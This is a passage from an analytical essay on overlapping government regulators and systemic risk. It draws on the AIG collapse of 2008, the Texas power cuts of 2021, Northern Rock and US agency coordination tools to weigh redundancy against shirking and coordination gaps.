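The political scientist Martin Landau thought government needed more duplication. His 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with a flight that developed a rudder problem but landed safely because the pilot could use other features of the aircraft. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and said this was why it was reliable. On this view, reformers who try to remove every overlap between agencies are removing the backups that make government reliable.

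Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes the mathematical core of the argument, which Landau took from John von Neumann. A reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, and each part added in parallel multiplies the reliability. Suppose each overseer misses 40 per cent of dangers, independently of the others. Two overseers together miss 16 per cent, three miss 6.4 per cent, and five miss 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 per cent. Cutting one agency's miss rate from 40 to 1 per cent would be enormously expensive, if it could be done at all, so five mediocre agencies may well be cheaper than one near-perfect one.

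Overlap has other advantages. Agencies that share a field can pool their expertise, and an industry has to capture several regulators instead of one, as Gersen notes. A second agency can also reveal errors the first would have missed. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch until a rival supplier, SpaceX, showed that one could cost less than $100 million. Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, argues that giving the same policy to several agencies of different capacity can look inefficient but still serve voters by helping them hold politicians to account.

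This is a strong argument for overlap, but single-issue agencies with carefully separated mandates have little of it. Suppose that five agencies each watch a different sector, and each again does its part 60 per cent of the time. If any one of them can stop the danger, as may be true of a cascade, they succeed 99 per cent of the time. If all five must do their part, as when each has to protect its own sector against a shared supplier's failure, they succeed 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent, of the time.

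Landau's arithmetic also needs the overseers' mistakes to be independent. A NASA report, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, points out that no number of backups can bring a system's failure rate below the rate of failures that hit all the backups at once. Suppose that 10 per cent of dangers are of a kind that no agency's training or data would reveal. To keep each agency's overall miss rate at 40 per cent, each must miss a third of the rest. Five agencies then miss

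0.10 + 0.90 × (1/3)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.104,

or about 10 per cent, ten times Landau's figure. Adding another five agencies would barely change it. Regulators who hire from the same professions and rely on the same consultants probably share quite a few blind spots, and a risk that arises between sectors is a likely candidate for one.

### When overlap helps and when it invites shirking

Unlike engine parts, people may put in less effort when they have a backup. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) built a model in which a political superior, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies then choose their own policies or levels of effort.

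A simple example combining Landau's arithmetic with Diekmann's game shows how much effort matters. Suppose that looking for a danger costs an agency 4, that an agency that looks has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, and that five agencies each gain 10 if anyone finds it. A single agency on its own would look, because its expected gain of 6 exceeds the cost, and it would miss 40 per cent of dangers. If all five looked, they would miss 1 per cent, but once four are looking, the fifth would add only 0.15 to its own expected gain, at a cost of 4. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each looks about 16 per cent of the time, and together they miss (4/6)<sup>5/4</sup>, or about 60 per cent, which is more than one agency would miss alone. Counting the gains to all five, it would be worth having three of them look, but once one is looking, a second would gain less than its own cost of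 looking.

In Ting's model, agencies can also disagree with the legislature about policy. Redundancy helps most when none of the agencies shares the legislature's aims. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and several agencies can then be less effective than one because each is tempted to leave the work to the others. A legislature that can take away an agency's jurisdiction may not need a second agency. Gersen reads the model as showing that, over repeated dealings, the threat of termination can make even unfriendly agencies follow the legislature's wishes.

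Whether overlapping agencies help control systemic risk depends on why the existing ones are inactive. Almost every regulator wants to avoid a blackout or a banking collapse, but they disagree over which of them should do the work, so adding agencies may invite shirking. But if a regulator plays down a danger because its industry profits from it, another agency with different loyalties can be very valuable. Both situations occur, sometimes over the same danger, so a general preference for or against overlap is hard to defend.

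In US financial law, the securities regulator and the commodity-futures regulator can each enforce certain rules that the other has written. Gersen observes that each agency may hold back in the hope that the other will pay for the case, so adding an enforcer doesn't guarantee more enforcement. He doesn't show that either agency has held back for this reason.

Overlap also costs money and causes disputes. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a federal court fight between the US energy regulator and the commodity-futures regulator over which of them had jurisdiction. Judges often settle such disputes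 by looking for one primary agency. In a 1988 case, two departments both claimed the power to sign contracts for the use of certain reservoirs, and the Supreme Court gave the power to only one. Gersen objects that this habit undermines Congress's ability to use overlap as a safeguard.

Overlapping jurisdiction works best if the legislature can see which agencies are making an effort. Gersen warns that both agencies may shirk when Congress observes only outcomes. If a danger strikes once in a hundred years, Congress may have no outcome to observe for decades.

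## Two failures between regulators: AIG in 2008 and the Texas power cuts of 2021

Legislators could observe a failure between regulators in September 2008, when the insurer American International Group (AIG) was about to run out of cash and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion. They could observe another in February 2021, when more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power in freezing weather and at least 210 died. Several regulators oversaw parts of each problem. Official inquiries later traced both failures in enough detail to examine, at each step, who could see the danger, who had power over it and who had a duty to act.

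### Who regulated AIG

AIG was the world's largest insurance group, with more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. In the United States, the states regulate insurance. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), Texas led on AIG's life insurance, Pennsylvania on property and casualty, New York on personal lines and Delaware on specialised lines. A lead regulator coordinated the examinations but had no special legal authority. The states looked at AIG's parent company only where it affected the insurers.

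The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks ("thrifts"), supervised the parent company itself. It took on this role in 2000, when it granted AIG a charter for a savings bank. At the end of 2008 that bank held about 0.14 per cent of the group's assets.

The trouble started in AIG Financial Products, a trading subsidiary based in London. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects regular payments and promises to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. These work much like insurance, but a law Congress passed in 2000 exempted them from oversight by the securities and commodity-futures regulators, and the same deregulation kept the state insurance regulators out. According to *September 2008*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, insurance rules would have required AIG to hold reserves against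 the swaps and barred it from signing contracts that required it to post collateral.

### How the cash ran out

In 2004 Financial Products began selling swaps on pools of securities, many of them backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers). It stopped taking on new subprime business at the end of 2005 because it thought lending standards had slipped, but it did little to hedge the swaps it had already sold. The managers of some pools kept replacing older securities with newer, weaker ones, so AIG's risk grew. In August 2007 the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors he could hardly imagine AIG "losing $1 in any of those transactions".

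He was nearly right about defaults. AIG's first loss from a default came in the last quarter of 2008 and was only $15 million. But AIG also had to hand over cash as collateral if the pools lost market value, or if rating agencies downgraded either the pools or AIG itself. Each payment left AIG with less cash, which made a downgrade more likely, and a downgrade required more collateral. By the end of September 2008 AIG had posted $32 billion, or 44 per cent of the amount it had insured in this portfolio. The Congressional Oversight Panel traced the losses to 125 of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts.

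AIG's life insurers were meanwhile also taking risks through securities lending. They lent out bonds they owned and took cash as collateral, which the borrowers could demand back at short notice. Lenders normally keep such cash in safe, short-term assets, but from late 2005 AIG put much of it into mortgage securities, just as Financial Products was backing away from the same market. The programme peaked at $76 billion in 2007, with 60 per cent in mortgage securities. When AIG's collateral problems became known, the borrowers demanded about $24 billion back between 12 and 30 September 2008.

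New York's insurance regulator learned of the securities lending programme's purchases in mid-2006 but did not object, because the securities had the top credit rating. Texas's regulator found them in mid-2007, and several states then pressed AIG to wind the programme down. By September 2008 it had shrunk to $58 billion, and the parent company had agreed to cover losses of up to $5 billion. A New York official told the Congressional Oversight Panel that securities lending alone would not have made the insurers insolvent, because they and the parent together had enough assets. His department later said that the insurers could have coped without the parent. The Panel called relying on the parent's assets a big assumption, because Financial Products needed the parent's money too.

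On 12 September the parent had $8 billion in cash and expected to pay out as much as $18.6 billion within a week if the rating agencies downgraded it, which they did three days later. Most of the group's liquid assets were in the insurers, whose regulators, according to the FCIC, did not let cash flow freely to the parent. This restriction sensibly protected policyholders. On 16 September OTS restricted the savings bank's dealings with the rest of the group. By then each regulator was protecting its own part of AIG, and the parent had to get the cash it lacked from the Federal Reserve, which had never supervised the company. Government support eventually reached $182 billion.

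The Federal Reserve was worried about AIG's trading partners. AIG's largest set of swaps, worth $379 billion at the end of 2007, covered ordinary loans held by European banks. These swaps had little to do with the cash shortage, but they let the banks hold less capital. In an example from the Congressional Oversight Panel, a bank with $1 billion of loans might need $80 million of capital, and much less once AIG's French banking subsidiary had guaranteed the safest $920 million. The rules allowed this because they treated a claim on another bank as safer than a loan to a household or company. If AIG had gone bankrupt, all these banks would have needed more capital at once, during a panic.

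| Link | Who could see it | Who had power over it | Whose duty it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps on mortgage pools | OTS, which could examine the unit | Nobody over the contracts; OTS over the group, within limits | OTS |
| Lending cash put into mortgage securities | State insurance regulators, from 2006 | The states | The states |
| European banks' reliance on AIG | Each bank's supervisor, one bank at a time | Bank supervisors, over the banks only | Nobody, for the total |
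| Combined demands on the parent's cash | OTS | OTS, within limits | OTS |

The entries for OTS are the disputed ones.

### Did the supervisor lack power or fail to use it?

The Congressional Oversight Panel wrote that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised AIG's parent company, "had the power and the duty" to spot the risk and make AIG reduce it. But within two pages it also said, citing OTS staff, that the swaps business fell outside the agency's authority.

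OTS arguably lacked the power to intervene because Congress had told it to keep savings banks safe. It could restrict other parts of a group only with reasonable cause to believe that they seriously endangered the savings bank. AIG's savings bank was tiny, and OTS considered it well capitalised. OTS (2010) also pointed out in testimony to the Panel that Financial Products had been operating long before 2000. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the FCIC that expecting the agency to supervise all of AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant".

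The evidence that OTS failed to use the power it had is stronger. The point about dates doesn't help the agency much, because Financial Products launched its swaps on subprime mortgage pools only in 2004. OTS had also sought a larger role. European Union law required foreign financial groups to have a home supervisor for the whole group, and OTS worked to persuade European regulators that it qualified. It promised continuous on-site reviews of "AIG and its subsidiaries". In January 2007 the French bank regulator accepted OTS as an equivalent supervisor, which freed Financial Products from most British and European oversight. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that this gave OTS no new legal powers. European regulators had therefore deferred to OTS for supervision it later said it had no authority to provide.

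OTS was able to examine Financial Products, and in July 2007, a week before Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral, it carried out a limited review. It concluded that the risk in the swaps was too small to measure and postponed a closer look, citing a shortage of time and staff. That November the Texas insurance regulator told OTS about the securities lending problem, including $1 billion of unrealised losses, first in a meeting of AIG's regulators and then privately. OTS did not follow up. It wrote to AIG about the company's poor risk management in March 2008, but in August it was still telling the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash. It began an in-depth review of the swaps ten days before AIG asked the Federal Reserve for help, and finished more than a month after the rescue.

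Scott Polakoff, the acting director of OTS, later testified that the agency should have told AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005, which implies that it could have done so.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the power to regulate the swaps with the power to supervise the group that sold them. No US agency could set capital or collateral rules for the swaps, but OTS could examine the group and press the parent, which guaranteed the unit's debts, to keep more cash. If OTS could link the danger to the group's savings bank, it could also restrict the swaps business. It is uncertain whether a court would have upheld such an order for so small a bank, and OTS never tried to impose one. The FCIC seems right to have concluded that OTS failed to use its authority effectively and also lacked the ability to supervise a company of that size.

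A more capable supervisor might still have failed. AIG sold the subprime swaps for only about two years, before most people saw anything wrong, and the Congressional Oversight Panel thought it unlikely that better regulation would have stopped a build-up that AIG's managers did not understand. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the FCIC, discounted derivatives (the family of contracts that includes swaps) as a cause of the crisis and put more weight on policies promoting home ownership (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). His point may be fair for the crisis as a whole, but AIG's own collapse is very hard to explain without the swaps.

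### Gas that needed power, and power that needed gas

In Texas, the Public Utility Commission regulates electricity, and the Railroad Commission, despite its name, regulates oil and gas. A grid operator called ERCOT balances supply and demand for about 90 per cent of the state's electricity use. At the national level, a body called NERC develops mandatory reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

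About half of ERCOT's generating capacity burned gas in 2021, and many of the wells, processing plants and compressors that supplied the gas ran on electricity. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reconstructs what happened when the gas and power systems both froze.

Gas production began to fall around 7 February as wells froze, and a few days later ice began to reduce the output of wind turbines. Demand in ERCOT reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts on the evening of 14 February. Power stations then began to fail in large numbers, and at 1:20 the next morning ERCOT ordered the first power cuts. The grid's frequency, which drops when demand exceeds supply, was still falling. At one point operators had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire ERCOT grid. They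 prevented this by cutting off more customers.

The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening and lasted nearly three days. Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring states, they were the largest that US grid operators had ever ordered. For more than two days ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half its record winter demand.

Most of the 210 deaths were connected to the loss of power. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. More than 14 million people had to boil their water because burst pipes and power cuts had lowered the pressure.

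FERC and NERC counted 4,124 breakdowns, reductions in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units across Texas and the neighbouring states. They attributed 44.2 per cent to freezing equipment, 31.4 per cent to fuel problems and 21 per cent to mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell. Gas accounted for most of the fuel problems and 27.3 per cent of all the failures.

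In the best-known part of the Texas failure, power cuts stopped gas production, and the lack of gas then stopped power stations. Many gas sites were missing from the lists of critical customers that utilities spare when they cut power. The application form may have been part of the reason, because it excluded "field services" and could have discouraged gas producers from applying.

But the loop was a fairly small part of the disaster. FERC and NERC give two figures for the share of the fall in gas production that came from lost power, 21.5 and 23.5 per cent. Taking 22 per cent, and assuming that the gas-related failures at power stations followed the fall in production, the share of all failures that went through the loop is roughly

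0.22 × 0.273 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent. This is only an order of magnitude, because contracts and low pipeline pressure also kept gas from power stations. Even so, it may be too high as a measure of the damage from ERCOT's orders, since storm damage also cut power to gas sites. The timing points the same way. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel trouble, 60 per cent had already failed or lost output before ERCOT cut off anyone.

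### Who could have prepared Texas for the cold

Existing regulators had clear authority over the largest cause, frozen power stations. After a similar but smaller failure in 2011, federal investigators recommended specific protections against freezing. The Public Utility Commission and ERCOT already required power stations to have winter plans and follow them, but set no minimum content for the plans and no deadline for finishing the work. In 2021, about 82 per cent of the owners that had declared themselves ready for winter had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. Across the wider region, 81 per cent of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures the owners had said their units could handle.

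FERC and NERC could have acted too. Their staff made recommendations after 2011 and NERC published guidance, but FERC did not approve a mandatory standard for cold-weather plans until August 2021, six months after the storm. Over 40 per cent of the owners questioned in ERCOT and the neighbouring Gulf states said they had not followed specific earlier recommendations.

After 2011, power station owners had asked who would pay to protect their plants from the cold. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas valued the electricity that Texans went without in 2021 at $4.3 billion. If such a storm came once in ten years, preventing that loss would be worth up to $430 million a year. They also cited estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the wider damage, which would justify spending $8 billion to $13 billion a year. Most of this benefit would go to people other than the power stations'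 owners.

Gas producers had even less reason to prepare. Texas gas production had fallen by 22 per cent in the 2011 cold, and in 2021 it fell by 70 per cent at its lowest point, compared with the January average. Yet producers had no general legal duty to protect their equipment against cold. A producer whose well freezes loses some sales, while households that depend on the gas may lose their heating. The Public Utility Commission, which was responsible for the electricity supply, could not order gas producers to insulate their pipes. The Railroad Commission oversaw the wells but was not responsible for electricity. FERC and NERC found a similar gap at the federal level, where no single agency appeared responsible for the reliability of the whole interstate pipeline system.

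The regulators also lacked a shared understanding of how gas and power depended on each other. Gas companies knew which of their sites mattered most, and utilities knew which circuits served which meters. ERCOT decided how much power to cut, and the utilities chose which circuits to shut off, often without knowing that a circuit powered a gas compressor that a power station depended on.

### The map that Texas made afterwards

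Texas kept its two regulators and made them work together. Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021, created a committee of the heads of the Public Utility Commission, the Railroad Commission, ERCOT and the state's emergency management agency. Its main task was to map the electricity supply chain, which the law, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines to include producing, processing and transporting gas for power stations. The bill also required weather preparation across the gas, electricity and water industries and provided for penalties, according to the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for the Texas House.

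The Texas Electricity Supply Chain Security and Mapping Committee published its first map in April 2022. The committee (2025) describes a map that shows which power lines serve which wells, pipelines and compressors, with emergency contacts for each site and live weather data. The agencies signed an agreement to share confidential data and update the map twice a year, before the winter and hurricane seasons. Legislators added the transport department to the committee in 2023 because repair crews need passable roads. The map now also covers water treatment plants.

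New rules require gas operators to tell their utility which of their critical sites need electricity, and require utilities to give those sites priority in an emergency. Operators must also prepare the critical gas sites on the map for extreme weather. The committee cannot itself penalize a gas producer or a power station operator, so enforcement still depends on the Railroad Commission and the Public Utility Commission.

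Protecting more sites from power cuts means longer cuts for other customers. Suppose a utility must cut 28 per cent of its demand, the most that ERCOT's operators ordered on 15 and 16 February 2021, and must keep another 25 per cent in reserve for automatic emergency cuts. If critical customers use 20 per cent, the cuts rotate among the remaining 55 per cent, and each of those customers is without power about half the time. If critical customers use 40 per cent, only 35 per cent remain, and they are without power 80 per cent of the time. Utilities raised this problem when registrations from gas sites increased sharply after the storm. Staff at the Public Utility Commission responded in January 2022 with a ranking that puts pipelines feeding power stations first and the smallest wells last.

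The Texas Electricity Supply Chain Security and Mapping Committee still depends on utilities for data for its map. It has to ask each utility which local power lines serve the critical gas sites, because the Public Utility Commission has no direct access to the utilities' maps of those lines.

Texas got through the cold spells of December 2022 and January 2024 without ERCOT ordering any cuts. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the map works. Neither spell kept the state as cold for as long as in 2021, and the new rules on weather preparation came in at about the same time as the map. Operators also did not have to choose whom to cut off, which is when the map and the priority lists matter most.

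### Which failures lay between regulators

The neglect of AIG's swaps fits the simplest explanation, a gap in regulators' mandates, which Congress had created deliberately. AIG widened the gap through its choice of regulator. According to the FCIC, it picked a weak federal supervisor and placed much of the business in London. That supervisor, OTS, concentrated on its main task of protecting savings banks and treated the rest of the group as secondary. Barriers to sharing information explain much less, because the Texas insurance regulator did pass on its warning and OTS ignored it.

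AIG also suggests that naming a lead agency does not always stop regulators from waiting for someone else to act. European regulators relied on OTS because it was the lead agency, so its appointment removed a possible backup without producing effective supervision.

In Texas, gas companies neglected winter preparation mostly because they would have paid for it while much of the benefit would have gone to others. Utilities cut power to gas sites because the relevant information was split between organizations. Gas producers did not need to seek out a lenient regulator, because nobody required them to prepare for cold. State and federal bodies could both have set firm winter standards for power stations, but for ten years neither did. This is consistent with each leaving the job to the other, though FERC and NERC offer no direct evidence of it.

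Two of the failures were lapses by agencies within their own remit. OTS did not properly examine a unit it had access to or follow up a warning from another regulator. In Texas, the Public Utility Commission accepted winter plans without setting a minimum standard for them, even though a storm had shown the danger ten years earlier. Better coordination with the Railroad Commission would not have fixed that, because a power station with frozen valves cannot run no matter how much gas reaches it.

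## Sharing, leading, merging: the ways to join up agencies

After the 2021 power cuts, Texas kept its electricity and gas regulators separate and had them share a map. Governments can also join agencies more closely.

In an information-sharing agreement, agencies promise to pass data to each other. A duty to consult requires an agency to ask for another's views before it decides. Agencies can also write joint rules, or let a lead agency run a process in which the others keep their own powers. A standing council regularly brings together the heads of several agencies. In central review, an office close to the president or prime minister checks what agencies propose. A merger puts the agencies under one head.

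| Form | Cause of neglect it can remove | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing agreement | Information held apart | Weak incentives to act | Staff time and a higher risk of leaks |
| Duty to consult | Ignorance of effects in other fields | The deciding agency's freedom, usually, to refuse | Delay |
| Joint rules | Firms playing one regulator off against another | Dangers that the agencies do not want to tackle | A lot of staff time |
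| Lead agency | Waiting for another agency to act | The lead agency's own blind spots | Other agencies may stop checking |
| Standing council | Information held apart; disputes over who should act | Members' separate goals | Blurred responsibility |
| Central review | Costs in one field, benefits in another | Dangers on which no agency has proposed anything | Delay and political pressure |
| Merger | Most of these, but only between the merged parts | Risks that cross the new agency's outer boundary | Disruption, and some goals crowding out others |

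The seven ways are listed only roughly from weak to strong. Some duties to consult amount to a veto, for example, while some councils have no power to give orders. None of the seven creates a power that no agency has by law, so filling that kind of gap also takes legislation.

The choice of arrangement matters in the earlier example of a backup for the payment system, which would cost banks 10 and save banks, hospitals and airlines 6 each. An agreement to share information would not help, and a bank regulator that had to consult the hospital and aviation regulators could still lawfully refuse to require the backup. A central reviewer with the power to decide, or a single regulator for all three sectors, would weigh the total saving of 18 against the cost of 10 and require it. A regulator that combined banking with insurance would require it only if insurers gained more than 4.

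### Four kinds of shared authority

Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) studies how US agencies work together when Congress gives several of them a part in the same problem. They distinguish four such situations, and avoid the word "redundancy" because the agencies seldom do exactly the same work.

Congress sometimes gives two agencies the same function, as when both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law. Congress can also give agencies related assignments, in which they do the same job for different products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets safety standards for most food, but the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat and poultry. Agencies have interacting assignments when their main missions differ but they need each other for some tasks, as when border agents patrol land that the Forest Service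 manages. Congress may also require concurrence, so that a project such as a power line across federal land needs several agencies' approval.

Freeman and Rossi connect systemic risk mainly with related assignments, where many agencies each hold a piece of a problem and none is responsible for the whole. This division can itself make the risk worse, as in their main example, US financial regulation. Concurrence, where every agency must approve a project, causes the opposite problem because any one of them can block it. If nine agencies decide independently and each approves 90 per cent of applications, only about 39 per cent (0.9<sup>9</sup>) get through.

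### How the lighter tools work

The most common tool is the memorandum of understanding, a short agreement that courts generally will not enforce. These agreements multiply quickly. Freeman and Rossi cite a count of more than 15 federal agencies and 71 agreements in food safety alone. Fifteen agencies form 105 pairs, so even if each of the 71 agreements covered a different pair, about a third of the pairs would have none.

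Agencies can also sign an agreement and then carry on as before. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays to new power lines on federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 introduced deadlines and a single shared record. It also moved the lead role from the Department of Energy to the departments that manage the land, or to the energy regulator FERC for other projects. Freeman and Rossi credit this version with preventing duplicated work, though they give no figures for how long permits then took.

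Duties to consult vary greatly in strength. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when it registers a pesticide, which adds little, since it could do so anyway. When it writes pesticide rules, it must ask the Department of Agriculture for comments and publish a reply to any that arrive in time. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses a hydropower dam, it must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds, and explains in writing, that they conflict with the law. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste unless the EPA agrees.

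A stronger duty makes an agency take outside advice more seriously, but the advice must also come early enough to affect its decisions. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the offshore drilling regulator had apparently made its decisions by the time the federal ocean agency raised environmental concerns.

Joint rules require agencies to work together much more closely. In 2009 US carmakers faced the prospect of separate federal standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gases, plus California's own greenhouse gas standards. The two federal agencies used different computer models, and only one agency could let manufacturers pay fines instead of complying. President Obama announced that the two agencies would write their standards together. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and agreed on matching tests, reports and credits for manufacturers. Each agency kept its own model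 but improved it with the other's data.

Such joint rules are rare. There were 139 in 2010, or 3.9 per cent of all federal rules. They probably work best when each agency has something to gain. According to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily, without an order from Congress or the president. This is an encouraging sign that they are willing to cooperate, but voluntary cooperation doesn't help much when one sector has to pay for a safeguard that benefits others.

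In principle, a central office can take on that kind of problem. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews important draft rules and circulates them to other agencies for comment. Freeman and Rossi point out that this happens late, when the agency has usually made up its mind. When they wrote, the review also left out independent agencies, including the main financial regulators, though a 2025 presidential order extended it to most of them. A more basic limit is that the office mostly reacts to what agencies propose, so if every agency ignores a danger, it has no draft rule to review.

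Central offices can also overlook risks. In 2015 a British parliamentary committee complained that the government's National Risk Register omitted financial and economic risks, so the government did not consider them alongside dangers such as pandemic flu and antimicrobial resistance (UK Parliament, *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash*).

### The case against merging

Freeman and Rossi prefer coordination to merger in most cases, for three reasons. First, mergers are politically difficult because congressional committees, officials and interest groups defend the existing agencies. In 2010, for example, Congress kept the securities and commodity-futures regulators separate despite proposals to combine them. Second, a president cannot carry out a large reorganisation without Congress. Third, a merger may only turn a dispute between agencies into a dispute within one, while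 losing the benefits of separate expertise and of agencies checking each other.

The first two reasons are about whether a merger is possible, and only the third is about whether it would work. The evidence on the third consists of examples, with no systematic comparison of merged and coordinated agencies. As a White House adviser on energy and climate in 2009 and 2010, Freeman had also worked on several of the initiatives they describe, so she knew them well but was hardly a neutral judge.

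Coordination can also weaken accountability. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that when Congress orders agencies to coordinate, it can become less clear who answers to the president for the result. Freeman and Rossi themselves accept that somebody at the centre has to step in when agencies are in serious conflict or refuse to cooperate.

### Three agencies for biotechnology

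In 1986 the White House brokered an agreement on jurisdiction, the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided genetically engineered products among three agencies under existing laws. Broadly, the FDA took food and drugs, the EPA took pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture took plants that might be pests.

The framework made it easier for developers to find the right agency, but a few products fell outside the existing rules. The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants under its authority over plant pests. Its rules covered most early engineered crops because developers had used genetic material from a bacterium that infects plants. In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts presented a weedkiller-resistant bluegrass made without any such material, and the department concluded that its rules did not apply. Since the grass was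 neither a human food nor a pesticide, the other two agencies had no obvious reason to review it. In 2016 the department reached the same conclusion about a gene-edited mushroom that browned more slowly, although the FDA kept its general authority over unsafe food. The FDA had declined in 2003 to regulate a fluorescent aquarium fish, partly because the fish would not be used as food.

None of these products was an obvious danger, but they show how a scheme based on old laws can miss new techniques. In July 2015 the White House told the three agencies to update the framework, noting that its complexity confused the public and made things difficult for small companies. EPA's *Update to the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* describes the version published in January 2017, which included diagrams, case studies and a table of who regulates what. The Center for Food Safety,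 a campaign group, objected in *2017 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology Released* (2017) that the update only clarified existing duties. That description seems fair, since FDA's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Plant and Animal Biotechnology Products* also presents the update as a clarification of current roles. A table can stop agencies from each assuming that another is in charge, but if no agency covers a product, filling that gap requires a change to the rules or the law.

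The courts have since changed what individual agencies must do, but not the basic division of responsibility among the three. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted from its rules some plants whose genetic changes conventional breeding could have produced. A federal court in California struck down that exemption in December 2024, restoring the older rules. The same court had ruled in 2019 that the FDA could regulate a fast-growing engineered salmon. In 2020 it ruled that the FDA had not properly assessed what would happen if the fish escaped, which meant that a food and drug regulator had to assess risks to wild salmon.

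### A single regulator that missed a bank run

Britain tried merging its financial regulators. Under a law passed in 2000, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) became the single regulator for banks, insurers and investment firms, according to the National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). It shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England, and in their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006) the three promised that each would have "unambiguous and well-defined responsibilities".

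Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, and in August 2007 it could no longer borrow enough from them. In September, customers queued to withdraw their savings after news came out that the bank needed emergency support from the Bank of England. It was the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. The government guaranteed the deposits and nationalised the bank in early 2008.

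Much of the failure lay within the FSA's own remit. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to ensure that Northern Rock did not pose a systemic risk. Eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had extended the time between major reviews of the bank from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers on how changing markets could hurt its business model, The Independent reported. Three people had headed the responsible department in two and a half years, and Birmingham Post's *FSA admits failings* reports that none of them had met the bank since January 2005.

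Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said it was "impossible to judge" whether it would have (quoted in Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). He had an interest in saying so, but even a supervisor who spotted the weakness in 2006 would have had to persuade a profitable bank to change how it funded itself.

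The boundary between the FSA and the Bank of England was also a problem. Britain had moved bank supervision out of the central bank in 1997, so the institution that made emergency loans no longer supervised the banks that might need them. The economist Willem Buiter called this the fundamental flaw in a post on his blog Maverecon, *Responsibility without information* (2007), and pointed out that Bank officials kept telling Parliament they had no information on individual banks. Nobody had taken charge of the system as a whole either, because both the Bank and the FSA said the law did not oblige them to analyse systemic risk, according to CMS Law-Now's *The revolution in bank regulation* (2009).

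The three authorities had known about one of the gaps since 2004, when they found weaknesses in their ability to handle a failing bank. The National Audit Office reported that they did not treat work on these weaknesses as a priority. In 2007 their deputies failed to plan for announcing the deposit guarantee that eventually stopped the run.

HM Treasury, the FSA and the Bank of England defended their three-way arrangement in *Financial stability and depositor protection* and blamed its execution. The House of Commons Treasury Committee also wanted to keep the arrangement, but said it lacked clear leadership. The committee proposed giving new powers over failing banks to a deputy governor of the Bank of England rather than to the FSA, to preserve some "creative tension". When the government then planned a council for financial stability, MPs complained that too many bodies were now responsible,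 where previously none had been, according to The Independent's *MPs attack government shake-up of City regime as 'a muddle'*.

Adair Turner, who chaired the FSA after the run, told Prospect that institutional structure was the least important issue. He said Spain had combined bank supervision with its central bank and Canada had separated them, yet people thought both had done reasonably well in the crisis. Two countries are little evidence, and Spain's banks later got into serious trouble. Turner was also defending his own agency. Parliament still decided to replace the FSA. Two regulators took over in 2013, with the one responsible for banks' soundness inside the Bank of England.

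The FSA merger had put the supervision of banks, insurers and investment firms under one agency, but this did little to address a danger that involved both a bank's funding and the central bank's emergency loans.

### Older missions in a merged department

The US Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11. (Freeman and Rossi say more than forty, but one of their footnotes gives that as the number previously involved in homeland security.) Several of these agencies already had duties that had little to do with terrorism. For example, the Coast Guard rescues sailors and enforces fishing laws, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) deals with floods and hurricanes.

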